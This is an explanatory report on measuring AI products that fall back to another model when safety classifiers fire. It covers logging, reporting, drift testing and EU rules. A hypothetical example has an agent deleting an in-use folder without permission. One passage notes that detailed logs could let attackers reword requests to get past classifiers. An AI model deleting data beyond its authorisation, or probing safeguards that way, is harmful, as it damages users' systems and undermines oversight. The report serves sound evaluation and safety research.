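| Claude Sonnet 4 routing fault, August 2025 | Server configuration and load balancing | No; the model name was correct | Often the rest of the session | Anthropic | None of the three; shares of requests and users |
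| Claude Fable 5's visible fallback | Safety classifier | Yes | In the app, until the user switches back; in the API, about an hour | Anthropic, and API developers for their own requests | Served-system value on the benchmark's tasks (blended scores); model-alone value (Mythos 5) |
| Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard, June 2026 | Requests about frontier AI development | No; the model name was correct | Not published | Anthropic | None of the three; an estimated share of traffic |

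In two of the five cases, every answer had the correct model name, so a log also needs to record the configuration behind the name. Outsiders could not see the router's propensities in any of the cases.

Separate proposals already contain much of a sound plan for measuring these systems. The rest is inference from the cases and experiments, and nobody has tested the whole plan.

### Name the estimand before the run

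The evaluator first writes down which quantity the result will estimate, for which tasks and over what period. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a general proposal for reporting AI evaluations, similarly calls for a task summary and reporting commitments in advance.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue that evaluators should assess the whole "deployment policy", which decides when a system calls a larger model, checks an answer or declines to give one. Assessing the whole policy corresponds to measuring the served-system value, the usual choice for a buyer. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

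The evaluator then fixes the settings, because they are part of the served system. Anthropic's developer documentation describes several that could change a result:

- **Streaming.** Without streaming, the API drops an interrupted answer and the fallback starts afresh, instead of continuing from the partial text.
- **Load.** If the fallback model has reached its rate limit, the API returns a refusal instead. A test that runs hundreds of sessions at once could therefore record more refusals than one that runs them in turn.
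- **Choice of fallback.** The default setting uses whichever model Anthropic currently recommends for that type of request, and Anthropic does not publish this routing for each model. Naming the fallback keeps it fixed.
- **Repeated trials.** The API recognises a conversation that has fallen back by a hash of its opening text. Two trials of the same task within an hour might therefore not be independent, because the second could go straight to the fallback.

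The scaffold also matters. According to UK AISI, one agent in its Inspect tool retries a refused request three times by default, while another does not retry.

### Record every turn

*Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) proposes a "route receipt", a short record of how a system produced each answer. Schmalbach surveyed the documentation of eight platforms and serving programs in April 2026 and found parts of such a record, but no complete one. Anthropic's API has since added much of the missing information for fallbacks.

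The table lists what an evaluator needs for each turn and whether each of these two sources includes it. The fields marked "No" in both columns are additions based on the earlier cases.

| Field | Anthropic's API | Schmalbach's receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Requested and answering model | Yes | Yes |
| Assigned model | Indirectly, through the usage record | No |
| Exact model version | Yes, for the fallback | Yes, and whether the name can move to a new version |
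| Classifier version | No | No |
| Router propensity | No | No |
| Trigger reason | Yes, though the category can be blank | Yes, in broad terms |
| Position in the session | No | No |
| Notice shown to the user | No | Partly |

Evaluators can number the turns and record the notices themselves, but only the provider can supply the propensities and classifier versions. The log should also include the platform. When Anthropic updated its biology classifier on 6 August 2026, the change reached its own apps and developer platform first, with Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and others to follow. For a time, the same model name could have had different classifiers on different platforms.

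Storing a few more fields takes little effort, but Schmalbach acknowledges that the surrounding work, including access controls, retention rules and support, is a real burden. A company could start with the fields it already has and add propensities only where it plans to use its records to compare models.

The log does not need to contain conversation text, which removes much of the privacy problem. Some entries are still sensitive, such as a record that someone repeatedly triggered a biology classifier. Researchers can usually work with random session numbers instead of account names, and the company can delete the link between the two after a set period.

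A detailed log could also help people get around the safeguards. An attacker who reworded a request and saw the requested model's propensity rise from 0.2 to 0.6 would know that the rewording had helped. Schmalbach suggests giving users simple labels, developers more detail and auditors the fullest record, with a note wherever a field is hidden. Auditors could then see propensities, while developers saw only the trigger's category, which Anthropic already gives them in many cases.

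Anthropic also tries to disrupt large-scale attacks by charging for some refusals that arrive before any output, including those in biology. Honest evaluators who test many requests that are refused this way also have to pay.

### Report four results together

The report should include the blended score, the strict score, the score on the untouched subset and the fallback rate, each with its denominator and a confidence interval. With all four, readers can compare products and work out the possible range of the model-alone value.

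Safety results need particular care because a block that counts as a failure on a capability test often counts as a success on a safety test. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), which tests responses to harmful requests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00 because the API's moderation blocked every attack before it reached either model. The untouched subset was therefore empty, and the scores don't show how the models themselves would have responded.

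Abbas and colleagues propose a minimum reporting set with eight parts: task success, reliability when the system chooses whether to answer, severity of failures, resource cost, human oversight, stability after updates, handling of memory, and quality of evidence. This set is broader than the four results above and would show, for example, whether a system that is cheap to run needs a lot of human review. But it does not require separate scores for tasks with and without a fallback, so readers of a fully compliant report might still be unable to tell which model did the work.

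The two sets work well together. The most useful addition from Abbas and colleagues is a count of failures by severity, because an average can hide a rare but severe failure among many successes.

### An example with 500 agent sessions

Suppose a software company is choosing between model A, which falls back to the cheaper model B when a classifier fires, and model B alone. The estimand is the difference between the two products in the share of maintenance tasks completed. The safety outcome is whether the agent deletes anything without permission.

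The company randomly assigns 250 tasks to A with its fallback and 250 to B alone, with one session per task. It randomises whole sessions because an early answer can affect later ones. Graders assess the results without knowing which product was used.

If an AI model does the grading, the company has to count the grader's fallbacks separately. Inspect's total for each task includes them, and a grader that reads a transcript about hacking could itself easily trigger a classifier.

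Here is part of the log for one session in the first group. The provider has agreed to supply the propensities. The model and classifier versions did not change during the session, so the extract leaves them out.

| Turn | Requested | Assigned | Answering | Propensity of A | Trigger | Notice | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | A | A | 1 | None | None | Listed old folders to delete |
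| 6 | A | A | B | 0 | Cybersecurity classifier | Shown | Read a security log |
| 7 | A | B | B | 0.02 | Earlier fallback | None | Deleted the folders, one of which was still in use |
| 8 | A | B | B | 0.02 | Earlier fallback | None | Finished the task |

B deleted the folder, but A had put it on the list. Counting incidents by answering model would attribute this one only to B, and removing B's turns from the log would hide it. The company therefore counts it against the whole product. The session also counts as a completed task, so incidents and completed tasks need separate columns.

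The fallback answered at least one turn in 40 of the 250 sessions, or 16% (95% interval 12% to 21%). It answered 240 of the 3,000 turns, or 8%. An interval for the share of turns would have to account for the clustering of these turns in a few sessions.

| Result, with 95% interval | Sessions | Task completed | Unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with fallback: blended | 250 | 188 (75%; 69–80%) | 9 (3.6%; 1.9–6.7%) |
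| A with fallback: strict | 250 | 168 (67%; 61–73%) | 44 (18%; 13–23%) |
| A with fallback: untouched subset | 210 | 168 (80%; 74–85%) | 4 (1.9%; 0.7–4.8%) |
| B alone | 250 | 165 (66%; 60–72%) | 5 (2.0%; 0.9–4.6%) |

The fair comparison for the company is between the blended result and B alone. A with its fallback completes 9 percentage points more tasks than B, with a 95% interval of 1 to 17 points. On the strict score, A would have seemed hardly worth paying for, and on the untouched subset it would have seemed to have a 14-point advantage.

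The safety result is less clear. The blended rate of deletions is 1.6 points higher than B's, but the interval for that difference runs from about −1.3 to 4.5 points. Five of the nine deletions occurred in the 40 sessions with a fallback. The handoffs may have caused some of them, or the sessions that triggered the classifier may have been riskier anyway. The company would need a different experiment to find out, such as one that randomly varies how much of A's history B receives after a block.

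The strict deletion rate of 18% counts all 40 sessions with a fallback as unsafe. That makes it a poor estimate of how often the product deletes things, but it is the upper limit for A alone. If one of the five deletions in the fallback sessions happened before the switch, A alone would have caused between 5 and 44 deletions in 250 sessions, or 2% to 18%. By the same reasoning, A alone would have completed between 67% and 83% of the tasks.

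Abbas and colleagues would treat serious harms as a limit that the product must meet, so that extra completed tasks cannot compensate for them. If the company's limit is 2%, neither product has been shown to meet it. Even if a product deleted nothing, the company would need about 150 sessions to show with 95% confidence that the product's rate was below 2%. The company should also check what the agent deleted, since nine temporary files matter much less than one customer database.

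### Re-run a fixed panel after every change

These results hold only for the versions tested. To detect changes, Abbas and colleagues recommend running the same set of tasks after every update, along with a new set that reflects changes in use. They measure drift as the probability that two versions of the system produce a different type of outcome for the same request:

D = Pr[ g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x) ]

Here g₁(x) and g₂(x) are the outcomes for request x before and after the update, such as an answer or a refusal. For a product that switches models, "answered by the fallback" can be another outcome.

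This measure can detect changes that leave the fallback rate the same. Suppose that 32 tasks in a panel of 200 fall back before an update and 32 fall back after it, but 12 of the original tasks have stopped falling back and 12 others have started. The fallback rate is still 16%, while D is 24/200, or 12%.

Agents also vary between runs without any update. The evaluator can estimate this variation by running the old version twice. If those two runs differ on 5% of tasks, an update that changes 12% probably had a real effect. Abbas and colleagues note that D can't detect a worse answer of the same type, so the evaluator still has to score the answers.

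Re-running 200 agent tasks for every small change could be expensive. A developer can save money by running the new router or classifier on saved sessions, then repeating in full only those where its decision changed, plus a random sample of the rest. Outsiders often don't know when something has changed, so they have to run a smaller panel on a regular schedule.

### What the EU's code asks developers to test

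The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers the most advanced models. Developers can follow the Code or show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement.

The chapter applies to models, not to AI systems, but developers still have to consider the software around a model as far as they can reasonably foresee it. Their tests have to match the expected conditions of use, for example by using equivalent scaffolding and tools. They also have to test how well their safeguards work, including against attacks.

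Developers who follow the chapter send the EU's AI Office a report comparing a model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when "fully elicited", meaning tested with methods that bring out its full abilities. This is close to asking for both the served-system and the model-alone value. The chapter also says that testing teams need the resources to find and fix refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. Scoring refusals as zero, as happened with Fable 5 on RareBench, could cause this underestimate.

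However, the chapter does not require a fallback rate or the name of the model that gave each answer. A developer could therefore report that its safeguards reduce a risk without showing how much of the reduction came from blocking requests and how much from the fallback's answers. The chapter also covers only large-scale risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so it would not apply to an ordinary coding benchmark.

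Developers have to update the report if a change materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. According to the European Commission, one possible reason for an update is a material change in how the model is built into AI systems. A new fallback model could qualify, but a routine adjustment to a classifier might not. A fixed panel would help developers decide which changes are large enough to matter.

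### What outsiders can still do

Under the chapter, developers should give enough independent evaluators free access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe. Those evaluators could measure the model-alone value directly. Most outsiders will not have this access, but they can still learn a lot from ordinary API requests.

An evaluator can give the same prompts to the requested model without a fallback, to the requested model with its fallback, and to the fallback alone. The evaluator then merges the first and third runs, using the fallback's answer wherever a classifier blocked the requested model. If the requested model answers 60 of 100 prompts correctly, a classifier blocks another 30, and the fallback alone gets 20 of those 30 right, the merged score is 80%. The evaluator can compare this with the score from the second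 run.

This design needs no router data. The separate runs show how each model contributes to the blended score. On long agent tasks, a large gap between the merged and actual scores would suggest that the handoff itself affected the results. The method cannot show how the requested model would have answered the blocked prompts.

Evaluators can learn more from refusals if they save any text that comes with them. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* reports 305 refused responses on one medical benchmark, of which 266 were empty and 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning. The empty responses are consistent with a block before the model began to answer, and the partial ones with a block partway through. Incomplete answers can't be scored fairly, but counting each kind helps show what the classifiers are reacting to.

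In Claude's apps, testers can turn off automatic switching so that a blocked request pauses the conversation. They can then identify the subset of requests that were not blocked without checking the label on every answer. For products with neither such a setting nor a reliable record of the answering model, the result is best treated as a score for the whole product on the date of the test.

Schmalbach also suggests two simple tests that outsiders could run. In the first, they would send a fixed set of prompts to a model name whose underlying version can change, and record when it does. In the second, they would trigger a rate limit or an error, where the provider's terms allow it, and check whether the response shows that another model took over.
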